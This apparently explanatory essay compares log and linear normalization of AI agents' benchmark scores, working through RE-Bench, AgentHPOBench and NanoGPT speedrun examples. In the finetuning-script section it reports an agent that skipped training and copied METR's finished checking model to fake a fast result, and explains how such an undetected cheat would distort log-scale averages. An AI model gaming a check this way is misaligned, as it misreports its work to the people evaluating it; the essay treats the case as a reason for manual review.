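# Log or linear: scaling runtime and loss before AI agents' scores are normalized

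## How a runtime or a loss becomes a score between 0 and 1

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it write code, run it, read the output and try again. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Marking is easy when a task has an answer key, but much engineering work has none. A program can sort a list correctly and still take ten times longer than it needs to, and almost any trained model could predict a little better. For such work, a benchmark's designer gives the agent something that already runs, asks for a better version, and measures one quantity on the result. That quantity, in its own units, is the raw metric. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, follows this pattern, as do many benchmarks from 2026.

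In a typical runtime task from *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents must speed up a C program that sorts 50 million random integers on a single thread. The program they receive, called the starting solution, is correct but deliberately slow, and takes 4.5 seconds. The reference solution, a human-written version that the agents never see, takes 0.35 seconds.

Other tasks measure loss, a number for how badly a model predicts. For a language model, it is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. Loss falls as the model improves, and it would reach 0 only if the model gave every correct next word a probability of 1. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has agents adjust the training settings of a language model that learns from web text. The agent sees the result of a first run,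 then gets five attempts and is scored on the last. The starting settings give a loss of 4.344, and the reference is a reported result of 3.425.

Suppose one agent gets the sort down to 1.0 seconds and another gets the loss down to 3.7. Neither number means much by itself. A normalized score places it on a ruler with the starting solution at 0 and the reference solution at 1:

n = (f(x) − f(start)) / (f(reference) − f(start))

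Here x is the raw metric of the agent's result, and "start" and "reference" are the raw metrics of the two fixed solutions. The designer applies the same function f, called the transform, to all three. If f leaves the numbers as they are, n is a linear score. If f is the logarithm, n is a log score. Metrics where lower is better need no special treatment, because both differences are negative and the signs cancel.

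For the sort that runs in 1.0 seconds, the linear score is (1.0 − 4.5) / (0.35 − 4.5) = −3.5 / −4.15, or 0.84. The log score is (ln 1.0 − ln 4.5) / (ln 0.35 − ln 4.5) = −1.504 / −2.554, or 0.59. So the program is most of the way to the human version on the linear scale and a little over halfway on the log scale.

The loss of 3.7 gives a much duller result: 0.70 linear, 0.68 log. The reference loss is only about a fifth below the starting loss, and over so short a stretch the logarithm is almost a straight line. The reference sort is nearly thirteen times faster than the starting one, which leaves the curve plenty of room to bend. (The near-agreement on the loss task depends on taking the logarithm of the loss as it stands. It can disappear if the designer first subtracts the lowest loss thought possible.)

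### What the transform cannot change

The unit of time and the base of the logarithm don't affect the score. Switching from seconds to milliseconds multiplies every runtime by 1,000. In a linear score, that factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. In a log score, it adds log 1,000 to every term, and the subtractions remove it. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every logarithm by the same constant, which also cancels. In general, replacing f with a·f + b, for any constants a (other than zero) and b, gives exactly the same scores. Only the shape of f, meaning how it bends between the start and the reference and beyond, affects them.

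Choosing between a log and a linear scale also doesn't change the ranking of single results within one task, because the smaller of two runtimes is still smaller after taking logarithms. Designers sometimes require transforms to preserve order in this way. *OR-License* (2026), a benchmark of operations-research problems that scores the expert's solution as 1, divides one objective value by another and so needs positive numbers. Where the raw objective isn't positive, the benchmark first applies a transform, which must be strictly increasing to preserve the original order.

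The choice of f, as long as it preserves order, doesn't change which of several runs is best or which of three is the median. It also doesn't change whether an agent beats the starting solution (n above 0) or the reference (n above 1). *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports a win rate beside its normalized score. The win rate is the share of rival agents with a worse raw result on each task, averaged over tasks. No order-preserving change to the metric can affect it, but it doesn't measure how much an agent won by.

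Clipping can make two programs tie, but it never reverses their order. Many benchmarks cap scores at 1, so two programs that both beat the reference get the same score, even if one is much better than the other.

### What it does change

The size of the gaps between results depends entirely on f. Suppose an agent keeps halving the runtime of the sort:

| Runtime | Linear score | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
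| 4.5 s (starting solution) | 0 | 0 |
| 2.25 s | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 1.125 s | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 0.5625 s | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.35 s (reference solution) | 1 | 1 |

On the linear scale, the first halving earns 0.54 and the third earns 0.14. On the log scale, each halving earns 0.27. An agent that stops after one easy fix therefore gets a respectable score on the linear scale but a weak one on the log scale.

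The difference is even larger when an agent does worse than the starting solution. An agent that makes the program ten times slower, at 45 seconds, gets a log score of −0.90 and a linear score of −9.8. In a linear average, one such run would cancel out about ten good ones, which is a practical reason to cut scores off at or near 0.

The choice of f can change which agent has the higher average score. In an imaginary example, two agents each attempt the sorting task twice. An erratic agent reduces the runtime to 0.5 seconds in one run and leaves it unchanged at 4.5 seconds in the other. A steady agent reaches 2.0 seconds both times. The steady agent has the higher average with linear scores, 0.60 to 0.48, but the erratic agent has the higher average with log scores, 0.43 to 0.32.

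The ranking flips because the two scales depend on different means. On one task, the average linear score depends only on the arithmetic mean runtime, which is 2.5 seconds for the erratic agent and 2.0 for the steady one. The average log score depends only on the geometric mean (for two runs, the square root of their product), which is 1.5 seconds for the erratic agent and 2.0 for the steady one. The ranking can also flip when scores are averaged over different tasks, if one agent has a single very large success and the other has modest gains on every task. The guarantee about rankings therefore covers only single results, but most leaderboards rank averages.

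The transform also affects how much of the distance to a perfect score an agent appears to have covered. In one of the ten tasks in *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents try to find a better way to prune a language model, that is, to delete some of its weights while doing as little damage as possible. The metric is perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. The original pruning method left the model with a perplexity of 53.4, and one submission reduced this to 16.2. The submission closed 71% of the distance to a perfect predictor when measured in perplexity, but 30% when measured in the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss and fell from 3.98 to 2.79.

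Chi and colleagues call 30% the correct figure because only the logarithm of perplexity is on the same scale as the likelihood metrics elsewhere in their benchmark. That is a good argument for treating perplexity and loss alike, but it doesn't establish that progress should be measured in units of loss. Xu and colleagues instead score a language-model training task linearly in perplexity, with the starting solution at 25 and the reference at 18. The choice makes little difference there because the range is narrow. A perplexity of 21 earns 0.57 and would earn 0.53 with a logarithm.

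A claim such as "the agent got 84% of the way to the expert" is therefore incomplete unless f is specified. The same result for the sorting program is 59% under the other choice of f.

### Why designers normalize at all

Results on a single task don't need to be converted to a score. Runtimes can be reported in seconds without choosing f. Conversion is needed when a designer wants one number for a whole benchmark. The 30 tasks in *AgentHPOBench* include accuracies in percent, a loss near 4 and forecasting errors below 0.2, and higher is better for some tasks while lower is better for others. In a plain average of those numbers, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy would outweigh the largest possible reduction in a forecasting error.

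Huai and colleagues therefore use the linear form on the raw metric, after reversing the sign where lower is better. Each task's score is then 0 at the starting settings and 1 at the reference, and all tasks count equally in the mean. The best agent in their main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averages 0.407 and beats the starting settings on 23 of the 30 tasks.

Giving tasks equal weight makes a score very sensitive to small changes when the denominator, the gap between the starting and reference values, is small. On one forecasting task, the starting error is 0.178 and the reference error is 0.175, so increasing the error by 0.003 lowers the score by a full point. On an image-generation task, gaining a full point requires improving the raw metric from 70.7 to 3.55. Huai and colleagues cap every task's score at −1 and 1 to limit the influence of tasks with small gaps.

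The choice of the two fixed solutions can change a score as much as the transform does. *AgentHPOBench* has one setting with about a tenth of the original training budget and another with the full budget. On the web-text task, the starting loss is 4.344 with the reduced budget and 3.698 with the full one, while the reference is 3.425 in both. On a linear scale, a final loss of 3.6 would score 0.81 from the first starting point and 0.36 from the second. Changing the upper reference also affects scores. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the Beam language model replaced theirs with stronger models during development, and averages from before and after such a change are not directly comparable.

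The result that scores 1 also varies between and within benchmarks. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) apply the linear form to the rewards of 26 long engineering tasks and name RE-Bench's normalized score as a precedent. The top of their scale is an exact answer for six tasks, such as solving every chess puzzle, an estimated engineering limit for six others, and a target set by the task's creators for two. The leading model's mean is 54.6%, but they warn that the results are not percentages of human capability.

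None of this determines which f to use, and designers often use more than one. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores machine-learning competitions linearly, from a do-nothing submission to the gold-medal threshold. For programs that run on graphics chips, it reports the geometric mean of the speedups (old runtime divided by new), which amounts to averaging logarithms. Xu and colleagues similarly use the linear formula for most quality metrics with natural bounds and a logarithmic one for runtimes. The logarithmic formula places the reference at 0.5 so that agents have room to exceed it; doubling those scores puts the reference back at 1.

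They use the logarithm because worthwhile speed improvements often span orders of magnitude. This is true of the sorting task and even more so of others in the set, such as one where the starting program takes 10 seconds and the reference takes a thousandth of a second. On a linear scale, nearly every serious attempt at that task would score above 0.9, and the benchmark would hardly separate them. A log scale spreads the results out, but that doesn't mean it spaces them correctly. Equal steps in a linear score remove equal numbers of seconds, while equal steps in a log score cut the runtime by equal proportions, whatever the starting runtime. People who read a leaderboard usually want to learn more than how much faster the program became, such as how hard the improvement was to find or how much it is worth to whoever runs the code. It remains open which f would make equal steps in the score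 represent equal amounts of some such quantity, and which quantity that should be.

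## How RE-Bench scores runtime and loss on a log scale

METR built RE-Bench to compare AI agents with human experts. Each of the seven tasks, which METR calls environments, has its own scoring rule. The README of METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), the benchmark's code repository, lists the rules and the values that the starting and reference solutions reach:

| Environment | Metric | Starting solution | Reference solution |
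| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimize a kernel | log of runtime | 1.56 (4.76 ms) | 0.47 (1.6 ms) |
| Speed up a finetuning script | log of runtime | 5.6 (272 s) | 4.54 (94 s) |
| Fix Embedding | log(loss − 1.5) | 2.2 (loss 10.5) | 0.26 (loss 2.8) |
| Restricted-architecture language model | log(loss − 1.5) | 1.81 (loss 7.64) | 1.13 (loss 4.6) |
| Scaffolding for Rust problems | share of 175 problems solved | 0.00 | 0.13 |
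| Finetune GPT-2 to answer questions | win rate | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Scaling-law experiment | loss at the chosen settings, plus the error of a predicted loss | 0.24 | 0.84 |

A kernel is a small, low-level program that runs on a graphics chip. The kernel in the first environment computes running totals of a function over a long list of random inputs. The finetuning script trains an existing language model further on 1,000 examples, and the agent must make the script faster without changing the model it produces.

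In Fix Embedding, METR shuffled the table that a language model uses to turn each word or piece of a word into numbers, so the entry for "dog" might now belong to another word. The agent gets the damaged model and a smaller intact one, and tries to restore the damaged model's ability to predict web text. In the restricted-architecture environment, the agent must build a text predictor without division or exponentiation, which rules out the usual designs.

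METR lists no logarithm for the other three environments. In the Rust environment, the agent writes prompts and supporting code to help OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust. A plain logarithm wouldn't work there because the starting solution solves no problems, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. In the GPT-2 environment, the agent turns a small 2019 language model into a chatbot, and a larger model judges how often its answers beat those of two other versions of GPT-2. In the scaling-law experiment, the agent may use only small training runs to choose the settings for a much larger run and predict its loss. This metric involves a loss, but the published values rise from 0.24 to 0.84, so METR must convert the loss into a score where higher is better.

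### Which logarithm, and what happens to it

METR doesn't name the base of the logarithm, but all eight published log values match the natural logarithm to the precision given. For the finetuning script, the published values are 5.61 and 4.54, which are the natural logarithms of 272 and 94. Base 10 would give 2.43 and 1.97. The kernel runtimes are in milliseconds, since ln 4.76 is 1.56, whereas the same runtime in seconds would give −5.35.

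The base of the logarithm and the unit of runtime cancel out of the normalized score. The 1.5 in the two loss rules is an assumed floor for the loss, and it does affect the score, because changing it changes how sharply the curve bends.

Agents also see the logarithm in their instructions. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication that quotes the instructions for the finetuning environment from METR's later version of the task. Under these, the score is the "log(number of seconds)" that the script takes, and the lowest valid result counts. Since the logarithm preserves order, the goal is still to minimize runtime.

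METR then normalizes the result. According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), an expert took much longer than eight hours to make each reference solution, and human experts averaged a normalized score of 0.64 after eight hours. METR left the scaling-law experiment out of that evaluation because luck has a large effect on its results. Four of the six environments left in the average use a logarithm.

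### The kernel task in full

The starting kernel takes 4.76 milliseconds and the reference takes 1.6. For a new kernel that takes x milliseconds, the two possible scores are:

linear score = (4.76 − x) / (4.76 − 1.6) = (4.76 − x) / 3.16

log score = (ln 4.76 − ln x) / (ln 4.76 − ln 1.6) = (1.560 − ln x) / 1.090

Suppose an agent cuts the runtime by one millisecond, to 3.76 milliseconds. The linear score is 1 / 3.16, or 0.32. The natural logarithm of 3.76 is 1.324, so the log score is 0.236 / 1.090, or 0.22.

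Cutting the last millisecond before the reference, from 2.6 to 1.6 ms, adds 0.32 to the score on the linear scale, as every millisecond does. On the log scale it adds 0.45, about twice as much as the first millisecond, because it cuts the runtime by 38% while the first cut it by 21%.

| Runtime | Log score | Linear score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.52 ms (twice the starting runtime) | −0.64 | −1.51 |
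| 4.76 ms (starting solution) | 0 | 0 |
| 3.76 ms | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 2.6 ms | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 1.6 ms (reference solution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 ms | 1.64 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 ms | 2.27 | 1.38 |

The reference is 2.975 times faster than the starting kernel, so a log score of n means a speedup of 2.975 to the power n. A score of 0.5 is a speedup of 1.72, and a score of 2 would be a speedup of 8.85.

Measurement error also affects the two scores differently. If a timing comes out 5% too slow, the log score drops by about 0.04 whatever the kernel's runtime. The linear score drops by 0.08 for a kernel near the starting runtime and by 0.03 for one near the reference. If noise is proportional to runtime, it therefore changes a fast kernel's score more on the log scale than on the linear scale.

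The linear and log scores diverge quickly once a kernel is faster than the reference. A kernel that took no time would get a linear score of 4.76 / 3.16, or 1.51, so every real kernel scores below that. The log score has no such limit, because each halving of the runtime adds 0.64, though in practice the hardware sets one, since a chip can only read its inputs so fast. Improving a kernel from 0.8 to 0.4 milliseconds adds 0.64 to the log score and 0.13 to the linear one, which is a large difference when trying to distinguish between two very good agents.

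On a linear scale, the room above the reference's score depends on how close the reference already is to the best possible value. The kernel reference's runtime of 1.6 milliseconds is two-thirds of the way from the starting runtime to zero, which leaves little room. Solving all 175 Rust problems, by contrast, would score about 7.7, because the reference solves only 13% of them. In the GPT-2 environment, a perfect win rate would score 1.48.

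### The finetuning script and the two loss tasks

Log scoring affects the finetuning script almost exactly as it affects the kernel, although the script takes minutes and the kernel takes milliseconds. The script's reference solution is 2.89 times faster than its starting solution, and only this ratio determines how linear scores convert into log scores. A runtime of 183 seconds, halfway between those of the two solutions, gets a linear score of 0.5 and a log score of 0.37. To get a log score of 0.5, an agent has to cut the runtime to 160 seconds.

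Because the log score has no ceiling in this environment, one undetected cheat can distort an average of log scores far more than an average of linear scores. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview recorded in December 2024, Neev Parikh of METR described an agent that skipped the training and copied over the finished model that METR uses for checking. If a script like that ran in one second and nobody noticed, it would score 5.28 on the log scale and 1.52 on the linear scale. METR's manual reviews of agents' runs are therefore more important when scores are logarithmic.

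In Fix Embedding, the logarithm applies to the excess loss, the part of the loss above 1.5. The excess is 9.0 for the starting solution (loss 10.5) and 1.3 for the reference (loss 2.8). This 6.9-fold range is much wider than in either runtime task, so the log and linear scores differ more.

An agent that repairs most of the damage and reaches a loss of 4.0 has an excess loss of 2.5. Its log score is (ln 9.0 − ln 2.5) / (ln 9.0 − ln 1.3) = 1.281 / 1.935, or 0.66. Its linear score is 6.5 / 7.7, or 0.84. Subtracting 1.5 doesn't change the linear score, because it cancels. The remaining improvement, from 4.0 to 2.8, would add 0.34 to the log score and 0.16 to the linear score. A reduction of the same size at the start, from 10.5 to 9.3, adds only 0.07 to the log score.

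The restricted-architecture environment has the narrowest range of the four. Excess loss falls by about half, from 6.14 to 3.1, and a linear score of 0.5 corresponds to a log score of 0.42.

### Why the log score is lower before the reference and higher after it

In all these examples, the log score is below the linear score when the agent's result is between the starting value and the reference, and above it when the result is outside that range. This holds for any positive metric where lower is better. Let s be the starting value, r the reference value and x the agent's result, with r smaller than s. In the loss tasks, all three are excess losses.

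1. The two scores agree at two points. Both are 0 when x equals s, and both are 1 when x equals r.
2. On the linear scale, a very small reduction in x earns credit at the rate 1 / (s − r), which is the same everywhere. On the log scale the rate is 1 / (x · ln(s/r)), because the slope of the natural logarithm at x is 1/x. This rate rises steadily as x falls.
3. The two rates are equal at exactly one value, m = (s − r) / ln(s/r). It must lie between r and s. If one rate were higher over the whole stretch from s to r, that scale would have given more total credit by the time x reached r, but both scales give exactly 1.
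4. As x falls from s to m, the log score grows more slowly than the linear score and drops behind. From m to r it grows faster, and it catches up exactly at r. It is therefore lower at every point in between.
5. Below r, the log score keeps growing faster, so it moves ahead and stays ahead.
6. Above s, where the agent has made things worse, the log rate is still the lower of the two. Each further increase in x takes away less on the log scale, so the log score is less negative.

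For the kernel, m is 2.90 milliseconds. Above that runtime, a saved microsecond earns more on the linear scale, and below it, more on the log scale. The gap between the two scores is also widest at m, as far as results between the start and the reference go. This makes it possible to say how much the choice of scale could matter for a single result in each environment:

| Environment | Start divided by reference | Log score when the linear score is 0.5 | Largest shortfall of the log score |
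| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted architecture (excess loss) | 1.98 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Finetuning script | 2.89 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Kernel | 2.98 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Fix Embedding (excess loss) | 6.92 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The proof works for any floor below the reference value, so replacing METR's 1.5 with another such number would change the size of the effect but not its direction. The direction reverses for metrics where higher is better, because the logarithm then rises fastest near the start. The log score is therefore higher than the linear score until the agent reaches the reference value.

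Results that fall short of the reference therefore score lower under METR's rules than they would on a linear scale. A kernel with a log score of 0.64, the experts' average across the whole benchmark, would run in 2.37 milliseconds and have a linear score of 0.76. In Fix Embedding, a log score of 0.64 corresponds to a loss of 4.11 and a linear score of 0.83. The experts' average can't be converted this way because it mixes environments and runs, but a linear scale would raise every score between 0 and 1 in the four log environments. This applies to both agents and experts, so the gap between them could grow or shrink depending on where each group's scores lie.

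Some results already beat the reference. Parikh said that particularly skilled people sometimes do so in certain environments, and agents have improved a lot since then. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) converted the scores to pass or fail, using the average score of seven-to-nine-hour human runs as the threshold. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists a 97% pass rate for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's pass/fail results. That human average is usually below 1, so a run can pass without beating the reference. But as agents improve, more of their results will fall where the log scale gives higher scores than the linear one.

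Negative scores should be rarer. Only the agent's best valid result counts in the finetuning environment, so an agent can secure a score of about 0 by submitting the original script before changing anything.

### What METR has said about the choice

METR gives no reason for the logarithm in the README or in the DeepSeek-V3 report, and Parikh didn't offer one when the interview turned to scoring. He even seemed to agree that there was no logarithm when the host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether the score was "just a linear projection of the difference in metric". Labenz gave an example: if the reference solution halves the runtime, an agent would have to cut it by a quarter to score 0.5. Parikh replied loosely that this was about right.

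Under the rule in the README, cutting the runtime by a quarter in that example would score 0.415, and cutting it by 29% would score 0.5. The README is the better evidence because its numbers are consistent and the instructions to agents match it. Labenz's description is accurate if "metric" means the logarithm of the runtime, which METR normalizes linearly. But his worked example is wrong for both runtime environments.

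Parikh also said in the interview that METR wanted tasks with a high ceiling, where even very strong performers could keep raising their scores. A log score for runtime suits that aim much better than a linear score, which can't go above 1.51. METR also wanted agents to make some visible progress early on, so that weak agents wouldn't all score zero. The logarithm slightly hinders this, since it reduces the credit for the first millisecond saved from 0.32 to 0.22.

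Parikh also agreed with Labenz that the first improvements are much easier than later ones. METR had arranged this deliberately by leaving some fairly simple optimizations for people and agents to find. If later improvements are harder, they arguably deserve more credit, and a log scale gives them more. But Parikh didn't make that connection himself, and knowing that later improvements are harder isn't enough to determine how much more credit they should get.

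METR (2026) later studied how much effort proportional gains took in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. It measured progress in percentage improvements, as a log scale does. Based on interviews with two frequent contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind recent entries, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took around 16 hours of human labour, or very roughly $2,500, and found that the effort per successful contribution had stayed fairly stable.

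If RE-Bench worked like the speedrun, equal steps in a log score would take about equal human effort. However, METR calls the speedrun estimates highly uncertain and doesn't use them to justify RE-Bench's scoring. The starting points also differ greatly. Contributors had broken the speedrun record dozens of times by the end of the period METR studied, while RE-Bench's starting solutions contain easy improvements that METR left in on purpose. The first 10% off the finetuning script's runtime may well take far less work than the last 10% before the reference, in which case even the log scale gives early progress too much credit for the effort involved.

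## Why equal gains become harder near an optimum

Later improvements are harder if they take more effort, measured in hours of work, attempts or computing time. One way to test a scale is therefore to plot the transformed metric against the total effort spent on the task. If the plot is a straight line, steps of equal size on the scale take equal effort wherever they start, so the scale measures difficulty. If the curve flattens, the scale gives late gains too little credit for the effort they take, and if it steepens, the scale gives them too much.

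The transform that converts a result back into the effort it took always passes this test. Whether that transform is the logarithm depends on how results on the task improve with effort.

### Three cost curves

Suppose each day of work removes 20% of the remaining error, meaning the gap between the current result and the best possible one. An error of 100 then falls to 80, 64, 51.2 and 41.0 over four days. Its natural logarithm drops by 0.223 each day, so the log plot is a straight line, and the error halves every 3.1 days. A log scale is exactly right in this case, while a linear scale counts the first day's gain about twice as much as the fourth's.

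Bisection, a textbook way to find where a function crosses zero, behaves like this. It keeps halving the interval that contains the crossing, and each halving costs one evaluation of the function. (Numerical analysts call this "linear convergence", confusingly, although it is the log plot that is linear.)

Many other processes follow a power law, in which the error is proportional to E^(−a), where E is total effort and a is a positive exponent. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/a) times the total effort. The error in an average estimated from random samples has an exponent of 0.5, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Scaling laws, the curves that researchers fit to language models' loss as computing power grows, usually have this form too, plus a constant for the loss that no amount of computing would remove. With an exponent of 0.3, each halving takes about ten times the total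 effort. Compared with its level after 1 hour, the error falls to half after 10 hours, a quarter after 102 and an eighth after 1,024. A log scale counts all three halvings equally, so it greatly understates how hard the last one is.

Equal proportional gains can also become easier near the solution. Newton's method for the square root of 2 replaces a guess x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1.5, the error falls from 0.086 to 0.0025, 0.0000021 and then about 0.0000000000016. Each step takes the same amount of computation, but the number of correct digits roughly doubles every time (quadratic convergence). If the starting guess scores 0 and the third new guess scores 1, the log scale gives the three steps 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57, so it overstates the difficulty of the last step. The linear scale is even further off, giving the first step 0.97.

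The table compares credit and effort as an error falls from 1/2 to 1/16. The last column assumes that each unit of effort squares the error.

| Error | Linear credit | Log credit | Effort share, fixed percentage per day | Effort share, power law (0.3) | Effort share, squaring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 to 1/4 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 to 1/8 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
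| 1/8 to 1/16 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

Engineering work on a program or a model probably doesn't resemble Newton's method, which needs a formula for the next improvement. That leaves the fixed percentage and the power law, which are hard to tell apart over a short range. Suppose a team has already spent 1,000 hours on a task that follows a power law with exponent 0.3. The next 1% reduction in error takes 34 hours and the one after that takes 35, so progress looks almost straight on a log scale, but halving the error would take another 9,000 hours.

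Near an optimum, it also matters whether the logarithm applies to the whole runtime or only to the part that someone could remove. Suppose a program takes 4 seconds, 1 of which is unavoidable, and each week of work halves the rest. The runtime goes from 4 to 2.5, 1.75 and 1.375 seconds. The logarithm of the removable part falls by the same amount every week, but the logarithm of the whole runtime falls by 0.47, then 0.36, then 0.24. A plain log score for runtime, like RE-Bench's, would therefore give less and less credit for equal work as the program approached its limit. (Subtracting the limit first would fix this, but someone has to estimate it.)

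### Runtime as a sum and as a product

The curves above treat the error as one smooth quantity, but a program's runtime is usually a sum of parts, which affects the gain from a single edit.

Suppose a program has three parts that take 60, 30 and 10 seconds. If the 30-second part is deleted first, the runtime falls from 100 seconds to 70, a gain of ln(100/70), or 0.36 log units. If the 60-second part has already been deleted, the same edit cuts the runtime from 40 seconds to 10, a gain of ln(40/10), or 1.39 log units. The gain is almost four times as large in the second case on a log scale, but it is 30 seconds in both cases on a linear scale.

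The edit did not become harder to write in between, and it may have become easier to find. A profiler, a tool that measures where a program spends its time, would show the 30-second part taking up 75% of the run instead of 30%.

By contrast, a change that halves the remaining runtime, such as moving the whole program to a processor that is twice as fast, saves a different number of seconds depending on when it is made. It saves 50 seconds if it comes first and 20 seconds if it comes after the 60-second part has been removed. On the log scale, the gain is 0.69 in both cases.

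Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, covers edits that speed up a part without deleting it. If the part takes up a fraction p of the runtime and becomes s times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Making the 30-second part ten times faster speeds up the original program by a factor of 1.37, because that part's share of the runtime, p, is 0.3. Once the 60-second part is removed, p is 0.75 and the same edit speeds up the program by a factor of 3.08. However fast the 30-second part becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 1.43 in the first case and 4 in the second.

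Whether equal work earns equal credit on a log scale depends on the sizes of the parts that make up the runtime. The following examples assume that every part takes the same effort to remove. If the parts take 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 seconds and so on, and an engineer removes the largest first, each removal halves the runtime and earns the same log credit. If there are ten parts of 10 seconds each, each removal earns the same credit on a linear scale, but on a log scale the first earns only 0.11 and the ninth earns 0.69.

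Training time for a language model equals the amount of text processed multiplied by the time per piece of text. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the repository for the NanoGPT speedrun, reports that by early 2025 the training time had dropped from 45 minutes to 3, a factor of 15, and the text needed had dropped from 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7. The time per token therefore fell by a factor of only about 1.1. Cutting the text by 10% cuts the time by 10% however fast the code runs, so percentages are a natural unit for much of this work.

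In real programs, the gains from separate changes may neither add nor multiply. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, gave agents 32 scientific applications to speed up and timed the complete workflow, so a faster kernel counted only in proportion to its share of the total time. They then timed an agent's improved version of QiboTN, a program that simulates quantum circuits, with each combination of three changes switched on or off. One change, which delayed loading some software libraries until they were needed, made the program only 1.01 times faster on its own. It made the program a further 6.3 to 6.4 times faster when added to a second change, which sent more circuits to a faster simulator. Together, the two changes made the program 9.6 to 9.7 times faster, and the third added no measurable speedup.

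Amdahl's law explains only part of this. The figures imply that the simulator change alone sped up the program by a factor of about 1.5. If the original program took 100 seconds, delayed loading would have saved about 1 second before the simulator change and about 55 seconds after it. Deleting the 30-second part, by contrast, saved the same amount of time in either order. Delayed loading saves time only if the program never needs the libraries, and the simulator change removed that need. Neither scale gives such an edit a fixed value, so effort and gain can be sensibly compared only for the two edits together.

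From a reviewed sample, Liu and colleagues estimate that 52% of 480 agent runs encountered a dependency that affected an optimization's speed or correctness (95% interval, 41% to 63%). In one run, the same source code for GROMACS, a molecular-dynamics program, ran at 0.29 to 2.12 times the original speed, depending only on its build and runtime settings.

Agents that improve model training run into the same difficulty. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents work on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, when Claude Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt the result separately but improved it together. In an earlier experiment with other models, described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026),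 an agent saved about 20 steps by removing components that had been hurting the result. A smooth curve relating effort to improvement can describe the average of many such changes, but it predicts little about any one of them.

### What the speedrun records cost

The main speedrun has produced an unusually long series of improvements to one task. Contributors compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss of 3.28 on eight H100 chips in the least time. The table combines Jordan's list of the first 21 records with the later total from METR (2026), which classified all 77 records up to March 2026.

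| Training time | Seconds saved | Reduction | New records | Calendar time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 to 22.3 minutes | 1,362 | 50% | 3 | 136 days |
| 22.3 to 10.8 minutes | 690 | 52% | 4 | 23 days |
| 10.8 to 5.03 minutes | 346 | 53% | 4 | 16 days |
| 5.03 to 2.93 minutes | 126 | 42% | 9 | 68 days |
| 3.00 to 1.43 minutes | 94 | 52% | 56 | about 14 months |

(The last row starts from a slightly higher time than the previous one reached because the organizers changed the timing rules after record 21.)

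Seconds saved are clearly the wrong measure of difficulty here. Record 2 saved 13.6 minutes and record 12 saved 2.2 minutes, but both cut the time by 30% and both came nine days after the previous record. Current improvements would barely show on a linear scale running from 45 minutes down to today's times. Wang (2026) reported in June that a system from the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, which is a 3% reduction but less than a thousandth of the original 45 minutes.

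Percentage gains reflect difficulty better than absolute gains do, though not over the whole history of the NanoGPT speedrun. Each of the first three halvings of the record time took three or four records, while the latest took 56. Later changes also save much less time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from a later stretch and roughly estimates that each saved between 0.5 and 4 seconds.

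Calendar time is a poor measure of effort because nobody knows how many people were working on the speedrun in a given week. Record 3 introduced a new training algorithm, Muon. The 120-day gap before that record may reflect hard research on Muon or a summer in which few people were trying.

METR's estimates of hours are more useful. METR puts the total at about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. The cost of each 1% reduction in training time rose sharply around record 19. It was about $200 before then, and METR estimates about $2,500 afterward, while training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5.

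METR places the bend at about $50,000 of cumulative spending, by which time the record had fallen from 45 minutes to 3.14. The remaining $200,000 paid for a further 57% reduction. From before the bend to after it, the cost per second saved rose 90-fold, from about $20 to about $1,900, while the cost per log unit rose 13-fold, from about $19,000 to $237,000. Over the whole history, the plot of the record against spending is therefore much closer to a straight line on a log scale than on a linear one, but even the log plot is straight only within the later stretch.

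Part of the bend may come from how METR counted effort. Most early records applied techniques that researchers had already developed elsewhere, and METR's estimates leave out that earlier work. METR used a language model to judge each record's code, and by those judgments an imported idea took about 2 hours per 1% reduction, while an original one took about eight times as long. Counting the earlier research would add effort to the first part of the curve and make the bend smaller, though nobody has estimated by how much.

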